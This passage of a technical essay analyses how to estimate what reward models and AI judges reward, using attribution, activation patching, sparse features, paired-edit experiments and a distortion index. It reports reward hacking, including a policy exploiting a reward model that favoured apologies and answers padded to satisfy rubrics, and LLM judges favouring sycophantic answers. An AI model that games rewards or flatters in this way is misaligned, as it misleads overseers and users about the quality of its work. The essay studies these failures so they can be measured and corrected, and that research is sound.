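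| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Skywork's score rose in a nearly straight line as Nadaf added more of each concept's direction. The paper takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction. But the library works at the final layer by default, where only the normalisation and a linear reward head remain. Adding any direction there is almost guaranteed to produce a nearly straight line, and the slope should be roughly proportional to the alignment. Dividing Skywork's slopes by its alignments gives 2.8 or 2.9 for all six concepts, so the slopes add little evidence beyond the alignments.

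The check would be more informative at a middle layer, where the later layers could respond to the change. It would have to use the gradient at that layer rather than the reward head, because in Skywork the score gap between preferred and rejected answers doesn't reach half its final size until about nine tenths of the way through the layers.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a control handle, which reliably shifts a model's behaviour, from an internal variable that the model uses to compute its output. Even if adding a direction at a middle layer moved the score, that would show only that the direction is a control handle, not that the reward model uses it to compute the score.

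The alignments also look suspicious. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so a reward model that favours one should disfavour the other, yet both have positive alignments of about the same size in Skywork. This is probably because the six directions share something unrelated to their names, such as the positive examples being more fully developed answers. Skywork also penalised confidence in the library's paired bias probes, though there were only two pairs.

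Overlap is a problem for the main quality dimensions too. Nadaf found cosines between 0.53 and 0.92 among Skywork's directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. If correctness and verbosity have a cosine of 0.9, and the reward head points exactly along verbosity, correctness will appear to have an alignment of 0.9 with the reward head even though the reward model responds only to verbosity. Estimating a separate reward weight for each dimension therefore requires pairs that vary one dimension while holding the others constant, or at least a calculation that removes the overlap.

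### Direct contributions and causes

Because the reward head is linear, the score can be divided among parts of the network. The final internal state is the sum of the initial token vector and what each layer adds to it. Skywork and ArmoRM both have 32 layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. This gives 64 components. Linear attribution multiplies each component's output by the reward head, and the results add up to the score.

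Nadaf used activation patching to test whether a large contribution means a large causal effect. Activation patching replaces one component's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer, reruns the rest of the network and measures the change in the score. The table gives the rank correlation between contribution size and patching effect size, which would be 1 if both methods ranked the components identically.

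| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Attribution thus failed to predict which components mattered. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward parts had the largest contributions, while the first two had the largest patching effects. Nadaf's explanation is that later parts of the network can compensate for one another but cannot recover what the early layers lose. Attribution also counts only what a component adds directly to the final state, so it misses an early component's influence on later layers.

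Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the table covers three pairs per model. The 64 components don't make up for the small number of pairs, because they might rank differently on another pair.

Patching may also have exaggerated the disagreement. Nadaf's library replaces activations position by position, so the fortieth token of one answer gets the activation of the fortieth token of the other, even if the two are unrelated. Patching Skywork's first feed-forward part changed the score by 30.3 points, compared with an average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers. A change that large suggests patching put the network into a state that no real answer would produce. The library includes a tool to flag such states, but the correlations come from the ordinary patcher.

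These results count against treating a component's direct contribution as a measure of its importance. They do not refute Wang and Huang's proposal, because the gradient at an early layer includes that layer's effects on all later layers, at least for small changes.

### Reward models with several outputs

Some reward models seem to avoid the problem by scoring several qualities separately. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained ArmoRM to predict 19 kinds of ratings from eight datasets, including helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and five aspects of code. A small additional network, the gate, assigns a weight to each predicted rating based on the prompt, so safety can count for a lot on a dangerous question and very little on a mathematics problem. The weights are never negative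 and sum to 1.

Most of the 19 outputs were strongly correlated with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each one. They chose the multiples to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset. With sᵢ for the outputs, gᵢ for the gate's weights on prompt x, and cᵢ for the multiples, the score is

R = Σ gᵢ(x) · (sᵢ − cᵢ · s_verbosity)

For each output other than verbosity, the weight is gᵢ(x). Verbosity's weight is its gᵢ(x) minus the sum of all the gᵢ(x)·cᵢ. If the gate gives truthfulness 0.5, helpfulness 0.3, safety 0.2 and verbosity 0 on the ibuprofen question, and the multiples cᵢ for the first three are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, then verbosity has a weight of −0.4. This is the negative reward weight that Wang and Huang's proof rules out. Verbosity's weight will be different on another prompt.

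Nadaf ignores this structure when computing alignments for ArmoRM and uses the average of the 19 output directions. As a result, code style counts even on a medical question, and verbosity gets a small positive weight before any penalty. Nadaf acknowledges that no single direction can represent a gate that depends on the prompt. This may be why the ratio of slope to alignment varies by more than a factor of two for ArmoRM but is constant for Skywork.

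Even the correct gate weights apply to predicted ratings. ArmoRM's truthfulness output predicts how GPT-4 would rate an answer's truthfulness, and a confident tone might raise that prediction without making the answer any truer. The reward weight on actual accuracy is the sum of each output's weight multiplied by how much that output changes when accuracy improves. Measuring those changes again requires pairs of answers. ArmoRM's outputs also overlap, so accuracy can enter the score twice, through correctness as rated by human annotators and through truthfulness as rated by GPT-4.

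Ratings on many dimensions are also expensive, so models trained on them often score less reliably. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) combined the scores of an ordinary preference-based reward model and a multi-attribute one. Picking the best of many sampled answers by the combined score gave worse results than using the ordinary model alone. Training the two models as heads on one shared network fixed this, and a single head's score then worked about as well as the two combined.

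They also prove that a high single score guarantees a minimum *average* attribute score, under assumptions that include a positive overall correlation between the single score and the attribute ratings. The guarantee can't supply reward weights, because a response can have a high average and still score very low on accuracy if the other attributes make up for it.

### Sparse features

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find out what a reward model responds to without choosing the dimensions beforehand. This second network rewrites the reward model's internal state as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If feature k has strength zₖ and direction dₖ, the score is approximately Σ zₖ(u·dₖ) plus a constant, so one more unit of the feature adds about u·dₖ to the score.

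*SAFER* (2025) applies this method to an existing reward model to look for features related to safety. Because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the internal state perfectly, some of the score remains unexplained. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) removes this gap by building the encoder into the reward model, so that the score is exactly a weighted sum of feature strengths. The version based on Llama 3 8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

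This did not make the reward model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with preference labels, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

GPT-4o named the features from the passages that activated them, so the names are guesses that need testing, and the passages are worth reading too. If the names are accurate, the weights are reassuring, since "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" have positive weights and "harmful actions and advice" has a negative one. But the passages shown for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions. If that line activates the feature, a policy could earn some of the feature's reward by ending politely.

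Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested one safety feature by multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else, including unsafe answers to the same questions. In a linear model, changing a weight can only affect answers in which the feature is active, so the test mainly shows that this feature is selective. A similar test for accuracy would be harder to pass, because a feature that responds to dosages may respond equally to correct and invented ones.

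Features also don't correspond one-to-one with quality dimensions. Honesty about uncertainty might involve dozens of features, and its reward weight is the sum of their weights, each multiplied by how much the feature's strength changes when an answer becomes more honest. Measuring those changes requires pairs of answers, so this method eventually needs them too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead starts with counterfactual edits. It explains individual preferences by how they respond to the edits, then looks for patterns that recur across many preferences.

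*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures a concept's contribution with a language model instead of the reward model's internals. It adds a direction for the concept to the language model's activations and calculates how much more likely a given answer becomes:

A = log P(answer, with the direction added) − log P(answer, without it)

Adding the direction for flattery should make an answer full of flattery much more likely. The paper then models the observed reward as the intended reward plus A times a coefficient, which acts as the reward weight on the concept, and subtracts that term. Subtracting it is appropriate only if the principal wants none of the reward to depend on the concept, which is plausible for flattery but not for length or confidence.

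### Where the gradient is taken

Each of these slopes describes the reward model only near the answers used to measure it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points for each of the first three references in an answer and nothing for further references. On answers with five references, the slope is zero, so references look like an unmeasured dimension, although removing them all would lower the score by 1.2 points. On answers with one reference, the slope is 0.4, which doesn't show that the reward stops increasing after three.

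The effort model depends on the reward's slope at the allocation where training ends. Differentiating the reward on the starting model's answers therefore gives the right reward weights only if the reward is close to linear over the whole range training covers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, a slope measured at the start would have had to stay accurate for answers almost three times as long as the starting model's.

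Reward models are also less reliable on answers unlike those in their training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes much of the problem to extrapolation: the policy explores unfamiliar answers, the reward model overestimates some of them, and those answers become more frequent as training continues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed.

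Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, explain why a small average error in a reward model doesn't protect the policy trained on it. When training maximises a reward R minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β), up to a constant. If 1% of the starting policy's answers contain a needless apology, and the reward model scores those answers 3 points too high, the average error is only 0.03 points. But with all else equal, the share of apologetic answers rises to 17% at β = 1 and 80% at β = 0.5. Higuchi and colleagues prove their results for a simplified mathematical model, not for language models, but the same exponential weighting applies to both.

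One response is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the existing preference data towards answers the current policy would write, which makes the reward model more accurate on those answers without new labels. Retraining changes the reward model, so the reward weights then have to be estimated again.

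Another is to detect when the policy has left the region where the estimates apply. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model with a compressed internal representation z and compared answers before and after reinforcement learning. They measured how far each new answer was from the starting model's answers, with average μ and covariance Σ, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

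d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This measure counts a deviation as larger if the starting model's answers rarely vary in that direction. If those answers follow a normal distribution, a chi-squared test can flag any answer so far out that less than 1% of the starting model's answers would be expected to fall there. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward consistently appeared as outliers, while the trained policy's other answers did not. GPT-4 labeled which answers were exploitative, so the result depends partly on the accuracy of those labels. A growing share of outliers would be a good reason to measure the slopes again on current answers.

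Before training, developers can also get a preview that takes little compute by sampling many answers from the starting model, keeping the one with the highest reward and measuring the slopes there. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used up to 405 samples per prompt to compare reward models this way, but the results didn't always predict the effects of reinforcement learning. With one earlier reward model, quality as judged by a larger reward model improved in reinforcement learning but declined as they selected from more samples. With another, which separates quality from length, quality declined in reinforcement learning but improved as they selected from more samples.

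## Estimating what a black-box evaluator rewards

Developers often train against an evaluator that they can only query. A proprietary judge returns a score or a preference but no gradient, and Nadaf concedes that tools that work on a model's weights cannot examine such a judge. Even for open reward models, estimating the reward weight on accuracy or honesty meant comparing pairs of answers, and these comparisons are the main source of evidence about a black-box evaluator.

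### The perturbation experiment

The experiment changes an answer in one respect and measures what happens to its score. To estimate the reward weight on accuracy for questions like the one about ibuprofen, a developer could do the following:

1. Choose a dimension and a unit, here one incorrect claim.
2. Collect a few hundred answers from the policy and edit each one along that dimension, for example by inserting a wrong dosage.
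3. Check that nothing else changed. Software can compare length and formatting, and people or a second model can compare the rest.
4. Have the evaluator score both versions. If its scores vary from run to run, score each version several times. If it only compares answers, show it each pair in both orders.
5. Average the differences in score and divide by the average change in the dimension.
6. Repeat the experiment with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, to find out how much rewording alone moves the score.

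Suppose the wrong dosage lowers the average score from 0.74 to 0.71, while a paraphrase raises it by 0.01. The wrong dosage then lowers the score by 0.04 relative to the paraphrase. Suppose also that making the text four grades easier to read raises the score by 0.09, which is 0.08 more than the paraphrase does, or 0.02 per grade. One incorrect claim therefore affects this evaluator's score as much as two grades of readability, whereas the principal in the earlier example treated it as equal to four.

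Changing one feature of an answer while keeping everything else fixed is hard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether the position of extra material in an answer affects the reward. In medicine, the reward rose by about the same amount whether the material came at the end (41.4 points) or within the text (40.3). In writing and dialogue, the two placements differed by 4 to 12 points, but the versions with the material within the text were also 14 to 17% longer, so length could explain the gap.

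An edit that adds text therefore needs a second control, which adds a similar amount of other text. The same paper tested a criterion that asks whether an answer stays in scope and suits the person asking. These are the shares of answers that the judge marked as failing it:

| Edit to the answer | Marked as failing |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Paraphrase | 56.3% |
| Delete the key sentence | 57.1% |
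| Insert a mildly inappropriate recommendation | 80.5% |
| Add terms from the rubric | 81.7% |

The 80.5% seems to come from the added text itself rather than from the judge's ability to recognise inappropriate advice. Adding rubric terms had the same effect, and deleting the key sentence had hardly more effect than a paraphrase.

### An edit test before training

The main edit test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed three rewards built from the same criteria: a weighted sum, a version that groups the criteria without rewording them, and ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses.

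| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, recommending a needless test does not lower the score, because no criterion penalizes it. In the effort model, avoiding needless tests is an unmeasured dimension. If the effects are additive, dropping the key advice and naming one more item would raise an answer's score by 6.4 points.

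The paraphrase raised all three rewards by about a point, which makes the small effects hard to interpret. The deletion's true effect on the weighted sum is a drop of 0.9 points if it left every other word alone, but about 2.0 points if it also reworded the rest of the answer.

ProRubric deducts only 2.2 points for the missing advice, less than for the needless test. This may be because its groups are all-or-nothing, so deleting the advice removes no credit from an answer that already fails the group. A better model might lose much more because its answers complete the group more often.

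To check how well the test predicted the effects of training, the paper repeated it in three other domains and added an edit that inserts correct, relevant material nobody asked for. The last column shows again how appropriateness changed after training on the weighted sum.

| Domain | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
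| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Medicine stands out in both tests and had the largest loss, but the forecast is poor for the other domains. Science should have had the smallest loss based on the reward for naming, but it had the second-largest. The paper attributes that loss to unrequested material, yet the reward for such material was smallest in science. Writing improved even though its reward for unrequested material was the second-largest.

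The test did better at comparing rewards within medicine. Of seven rewards tested there, the one that gave the most for naming an item (+7.3) led to the lowest appropriateness after training, and the one that gave the least (−3.9) led to the highest. The other five, which gave between −0.3 and +3.0, led to appropriateness scores within three points of one another, in no clear order. So the test was useful for identifying a very bad reward, but not for choosing among similar ones. The best result is also partly due to a criterion that nearly repeats what the final evaluation checks.

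A perturbation experiment estimates only what the evaluator rewards. The outcome of training also depends on how easily the policy can produce the rewarded change and on how much readers mind it. Unrequested material may bother someone whose baby has a fever more than it bothers someone reading a story.

The evaluator's mistakes can also become more common as the policy changes. For the untrained model, 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria were met according to a judge from the training judge's family but unmet according to a stronger judge. For the trained models, this share was 44 to 46%. As with gradients, it therefore helps to repeat the measurement on answers from later in training.

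### Rewriting twice

Editing hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it, but the model often makes changes nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this problem with film reviews and a quality that should not affect a reward model: whether the review starts with a vowel.

In one experiment, typos were added only to reviews that start with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions were free of typos, so the difference between their scores, zero, is the right estimate of the effect of starting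 with a vowel.

The method, called RATE, compares the scores of a rewritten answer and a rewrite of that rewrite, without using the original answer's score. If an answer y lacks a quality, y′ is a rewrite that has it and y″ is a rewrite of y′ that lacks it again. The estimated effect of the quality is then R(y′) − R(y″), where R is the reward model's score. If y already has the quality, y′ lacks it and y″ has it, so the estimated effect is R(y″) − R(y′). Averaging these differences over many answers gives the estimate for the reward model.

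Reber and colleagues prove that this average is unbiased under two assumptions:

- The unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the quality as when it removes it.
- The unwanted changes add to the score separately, so that fixing a typo is worth the same whether or not the answer has the quality.

The direction assumption is plausible when the rewrite changes a first letter, but much less plausible when it changes accuracy. A model may add a caution when it corrects a false claim and make the sentence more confident when it inserts one. The two rewritten versions would then differ in confidence, and rewriting twice would not remove that difference.

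In the experiment with typos, the RATE estimate stayed near zero however many typos the reviews contained. The estimate from a single rewrite got steadily worse as the number of typos grew, as did a simple comparison of average scores for reviews with and without the quality. A second experiment measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond only to sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate worked fairly well there, but it drifted as the researchers made the positive reviews longer than the negative ones, while the RATE estimate did not.

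Simple comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues conclude that the supposed bias towards long answers may come mainly from comparing answers that also differ in other ways. One reward model, built partly to reduce that bias, improved on its predecessor by less than the simple comparison suggested, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

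Adding a quality to answers that lack it can affect scores differently from removing it from answers that have it, and RATE can estimate the two effects separately. The effect of adding is usually more relevant for predicting how training will change a policy. If the starting model rarely pads its answers, the relevant effect is how much padding would raise their scores, not how much cutting it would lower the scores of the few padded ones.

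Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging how good the rewrites are is subjective, and that a reward model's sensitivity to a quality doesn't directly show how a policy trained on it will behave. RATE also treats each quality as present or absent, so getting a reward weight per incorrect claim still requires counting how many claims the rewrites changed.

### Comparing the evaluator with people

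An evaluator that responds strongly to a quality is distorted only if the principal values that quality less. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares evaluators' preferences with people's for five qualities: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It used RATE to produce 100 pairs of answers for each quality and collected three human judgments per pair. It compared the human majority's choice with the choices of four open reward models and three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

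The evaluators favoured structure most clearly, but it was the least worrying quality because people liked lists too. On structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, so reversing their verdicts would have matched people better. Across all five qualities, evaluators disagreed with people 39.4% of the time.

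The two kinds of evaluator differed on sycophancy. The language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. Comparing only average rates would have hidden that disagreement.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the paper counts ties. Participants could say that two answers were equally good, but the paper counts such a pair as a disagreement whenever the evaluator prefers the edited answer. Three paid participants per pair also give a noisy measure of what people want, and these participants aren't necessarily the principal.

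The comparison shows which preferences need correcting. In the paper, retraining the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had an exaggerated form of one quality reduced their disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy, two qualities the models had not favoured more than people did before retraining. A developer who penalises every quality with a bad reputation can therefore create new distortions.

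### Regression on described features

Regression can estimate what an evaluator rewards from existing pairs of answers, without editing them. A language model describes how the answers in each pair differ, for example by marking which one is more polite, and a regression estimates how well each feature predicts the preferred answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) is an early example, based on human choices that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. Its regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. With other measured features held equal, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful.

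Instead of writing the list of features by hand, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), cited in *From Weights to Words* (2026), aim to learn readable descriptions from the preference data. Fitting the same regression to a black-box evaluator's choices or scores is an efficient way to screen many features on realistic answers.

Regressing an evaluator's scores on features of the answers cannot show that a feature causes the evaluator's preference. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for each relevant fact and nothing for length, and every extra 100 words contain half a relevant fact on average. A regression on length alone will estimate that 100 words are worth 0.5 points, yet a policy that padded its answers with irrelevant text would gain nothing. Including the number of relevant facts as a separate feature would solve this, but only if someone thought to include it. Even if a regression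 predicts choices as accurately as a preference model, the two may rely on different features, because different features can predict the same choices.

Real data show errors in both directions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares how five features correlate with human choices in ordinary training data and in pairs edited to isolate each feature. The correlations for length, vagueness and sycophancy were about the same in both. People's preference for structure was considerably stronger in the edited pairs, while their preference for jargon was weaker. The paper suggests that a feature may be more noticeable when isolated, so some of the difference may come from the edited pairs themselves.

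A feature can also combine cases that should be separate. A single coefficient for "matches the user's beliefs" cannot distinguish agreeing with a correct user from flattering a mistaken one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the evidence on sycophancy with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. It finds that preferred answers in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but that ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. It therefore makes sense to use regression to find candidate features, then test them with perturbation experiments.

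### How many pairs

Nadaf's library includes perturbation tests for five biases, with one to three pairs for each. The test results illustrate the risk of relying on small samples. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive value means the model rewards the bias.

| Bias | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
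| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |
| Repetition | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Two differences drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero will give an effect size beyond ±2 between 22% and 30% of the time, depending on the software's formula for the standard deviation. By the usual convention, 0.8 is already a large effect. The opposite signs for confidence in the two models could therefore easily be chance. The infinite values result from dividing by zero, since a single pair has no spread.

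A large effect size can also come from a tiny but consistent difference, so it cannot serve as a reward weight. The sycophancy probe compares an honest correction with flattering agreement on a false claim, so a reward model that rewarded only truthfulness would also appear to penalise flattery. Nadaf describes the built-in probes as diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends at least 30 pairs per dimension, with confidence intervals.

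The number needed depends on the size of the effect, Δ, and the standard deviation of the score differences, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

n = 7.85 × (σ/Δ)²

The edit test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives realistic values for σ. The 7.3-point effect of naming an item has an interval of 5.9 to 8.7. If this is a 95% interval from 300 pairs, σ is about 12.4 points. The interval for the same edit under ProRubric is wider and implies a σ of about 20.3, probably because completing or failing a whole group moves the score in large steps.

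| Effect to detect | Pairs for the weighted sum | Pairs for ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 25 | 70 |
| 3 points | 130 | 360 |
| 2 points | 300 | 810 |
| 1 point | 1,200 | 3,200 |

Nadaf's minimum of 30 pairs would thus be enough to detect the reward for naming an item, but little else in the edit test. Even 300 pairs cannot reliably distinguish the 0.9-point penalty for deleting the key advice from zero, but they can put an upper limit on it. If σ is similar for that edit, the penalty is probably below 2.3 points, less than a third of the reward for naming an item. A developer may need only such a limit to decide whether a reward is dangerous.

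Testing evaluators that only choose between answers requires similar sample sizes. Distinguishing a 60% preference for the edited version from 50% takes about 190 pairs, and a 55% preference takes about 780. With 100 pairs, as in the comparison with people, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Asking more evaluators about the same pairs doesn't shrink that margin much. Similarly, thirty edits of one answer provide much less information than edits of thirty different answers.

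A developer who screens ten dimensions at once should also expect false alarms. Lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.5% to allow for this raises the required number of pairs by about 70%. The pairs are cheap to produce. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Checking that each rewrite changed only the intended dimension takes far more work, especially for accuracy, because the checker has to know the facts.

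## Ranking dimensions by distortion risk

A developer who has a principal weight w and a reward weight r for every dimension, in matching units, can compute the distortion index. For dimension i it is

Dᵢ = effective weight ÷ principal weight = (1 − λ) + λ · rᵢ/wᵢ

Wang and Huang suggest ranking the dimensions by D, treating a high value as a risk of too much effort and a low value as a risk of too little. The developer would then add monitoring or adjust the reward where the risk is high. The ranking is informative, but it doesn't mean quite what they claim and is a poor guide to priorities on its own.

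### A worked example

Suppose the principal and the reward give the four dimensions of the ibuprofen answer the weights in the table below. Each set of weights sums to 1, λ is 0.5, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The effort spent on each dimension is then proportional to the square of its effective weight.

| Dimension | w | r | Effective weight | D | Policy's effort | First-best effort |
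|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 42% | 53% |
| Completeness | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 42% | 13% |
| Readability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 8% | 3% |
| Honesty about uncertainty | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 8% | 30% |

Completeness gets about three times the effort the principal would give it, and honesty gets about a quarter.

### What the index ranks

Wang and Huang's Corollary 1 assumes that all dimensions share the same production function. According to the corollary, dimensions with a higher D get more effort, and a measured dimension gets more than its first-best effort when D is above 1 and less when D is below 1.

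The table contradicts the claim that effort rises with D. Readability has a much higher D than accuracy, yet accuracy gets over five times as much effort. In their proof, Wang and Huang correctly show that effort rises with the effective weight. They then conclude that it rises with D because w is "the same scaling factor" on every dimension, but w differs between dimensions. Readability has a high D because its principal weight is only 0.1, not because its effective weight is large.

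The two conditions from the proof of Proposition 1 give a corrected version. In the first best, wᵢ·gᵢ′ equals μ on every dimension, and under the policy, the effective weight times gᵢ′ equals μ*. Dividing one by the other gives

gᵢ′(policy's effort) / gᵢ′(first-best effort) = (μ*/μ) / Dᵢ

Because returns diminish, the policy puts too much effort into a dimension exactly when this ratio is below 1, that is, when Dᵢ is above μ*/μ. This cut-off is the same for all dimensions, even if their production functions differ, but it need not equal 1.

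If quality is eᵃ on every dimension, for some a between 0 and 1, the size of the distortion also has a simple formula. Let σ = 1/(1−a), and let sⱼ be dimension j's share of effort in the first best. Then

policy's effort / first-best effort = Dᵢ^σ / Σⱼ sⱼDⱼ^σ

D ranks dimensions by *proportional* distortion. In the example, σ is 2 and the denominator is 0.967, so accuracy gets 79% of its first-best effort (0.875²/0.967). The cut-off is the square root of 0.967, or 0.98.

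The exponent σ describes how strongly effort responds to changes in the weights. If a were 0.8 instead of 0.5, σ would be 5, and honesty would get only 4% of its first-best effort instead of 26%, although its D would still be 0.5. Where dimensions have different production functions, D shows the direction of each distortion but not which one is larger. With a cut-off of 1, a dimension with D = 0.8 and σ = 5 loses two thirds of its effort, while one with D = 0.6 and σ = 1.5 loses just over half.

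### The scale of the reward weights

The cut-off in the example is close to 1 only because both sets of weights sum to 1. Multiplying every reward weight by ten raises accuracy's D from 0.875 to 4.25, but it also raises the cut-off to 6.0. As a result, accuracy's share of effort falls to 27%, half its first-best share, even though the corollary predicts too much effort on accuracy. Completeness, with a D of 13, gets 63% of the effort.

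In the model, this change has the same effect as leaving the reward weights alone and raising λ from 0.5 to 0.91. Observing the policy's behaviour therefore cannot separate the scale of the reward from λ, so the developer has to fix the scale by convention. One option is to multiply each weight by the realistic range of its dimension, as in swing weighting, then rescale the reward weights so that their total matches the principal's. Any estimate of λ applies only to the chosen scale.

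Some training algorithms are unaffected by the reward's scale. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which presents a method for predicting the results of reinforcement learning, points out that the widely used algorithm GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards for the same prompt. DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, uses only which answer wins. Multiplying the reward by ten therefore changes nothing in either case. But when training combines an unnormalized reward with a fixed KL penalty, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten.

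D rises with r/w whatever the values of λ and the scale, so a developer who wants only the order of the D values can rank the dimensions by r/w.

### What the order leaves out

The index gives every unmeasured dimension the same value, 1 − λ. If the reward measures neither invented dosages nor a slightly stiff tone, the two tie for last place. More generally, D doesn't measure how much is at stake. In the example, readability and honesty are both 0.5 away from a D of 1, but the principal cares three times as much about honesty.

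Features that the principal doesn't want cause a different problem, because D divides by the principal's weight on each dimension. Wang and Huang use length as an example of a dimension with D above 1 for a principal who values conciseness, but such a principal gives extra length a weight of zero or less, so D isn't meaningful. The developer has to define the dimension as conciseness instead, and a reward that favours long answers then has a negative weight on it.

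The corollary excludes negative reward weights, which change the ranking. If honesty had a reward weight of −0.2, its D would be 0.17 and it would get less than 1% of the effort. An unmeasured dimension, with a D of 0.5, would no longer be the most neglected. The formula for D still works in this case, but once a penalty is large enough to stop all effort, a lower D adds no information.

### Ranking by the value a correction would regain

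A better way to set priorities is to rank dimensions by how much the principal would gain if the reward weighted each one correctly. This gain is the change in value to the principal when that dimension's reward weight is set to the weight the principal gives it, the other reward weights stay the same, and the policy reallocates its effort.

With total effort set to 1, the policy in the example achieves a value of 0.5014, and the best possible is 0.5477. The ratio, 0.92, is the cosine of the angle between the effective weights and the principal's. The economists' models use the same kind of angle, but here the policy's own share of the principal's objective narrows it. The table shows the gain from each correction at λ = 0.5 and at two other values.

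| Dimension corrected | Gain at λ = 0.2 | Gain at λ = 0.5 | Gain at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.0046 | 0.0255 | 0.0456 |
| Honesty | 0.0036 | 0.0255 | 0.0635 |
| Accuracy | 0.0004 | 0.0054 | 0.0176 |
| Readability | 0.0005 | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |

At λ = 0.5, correcting honesty gains fifteen times as much as correcting readability. Accuracy, whose D is closest to 1, matters more than readability because the principal gives it the largest weight.

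This method also ranks unmeasured dimensions that tie on D. Suppose honesty's weight of 0.3 were split between two unmeasured dimensions, avoiding invented dosages (0.25) and keeping a friendly tone (0.05). Both have a D of 0.5, but correcting the weight on avoiding invented dosages gains 25 times as much.

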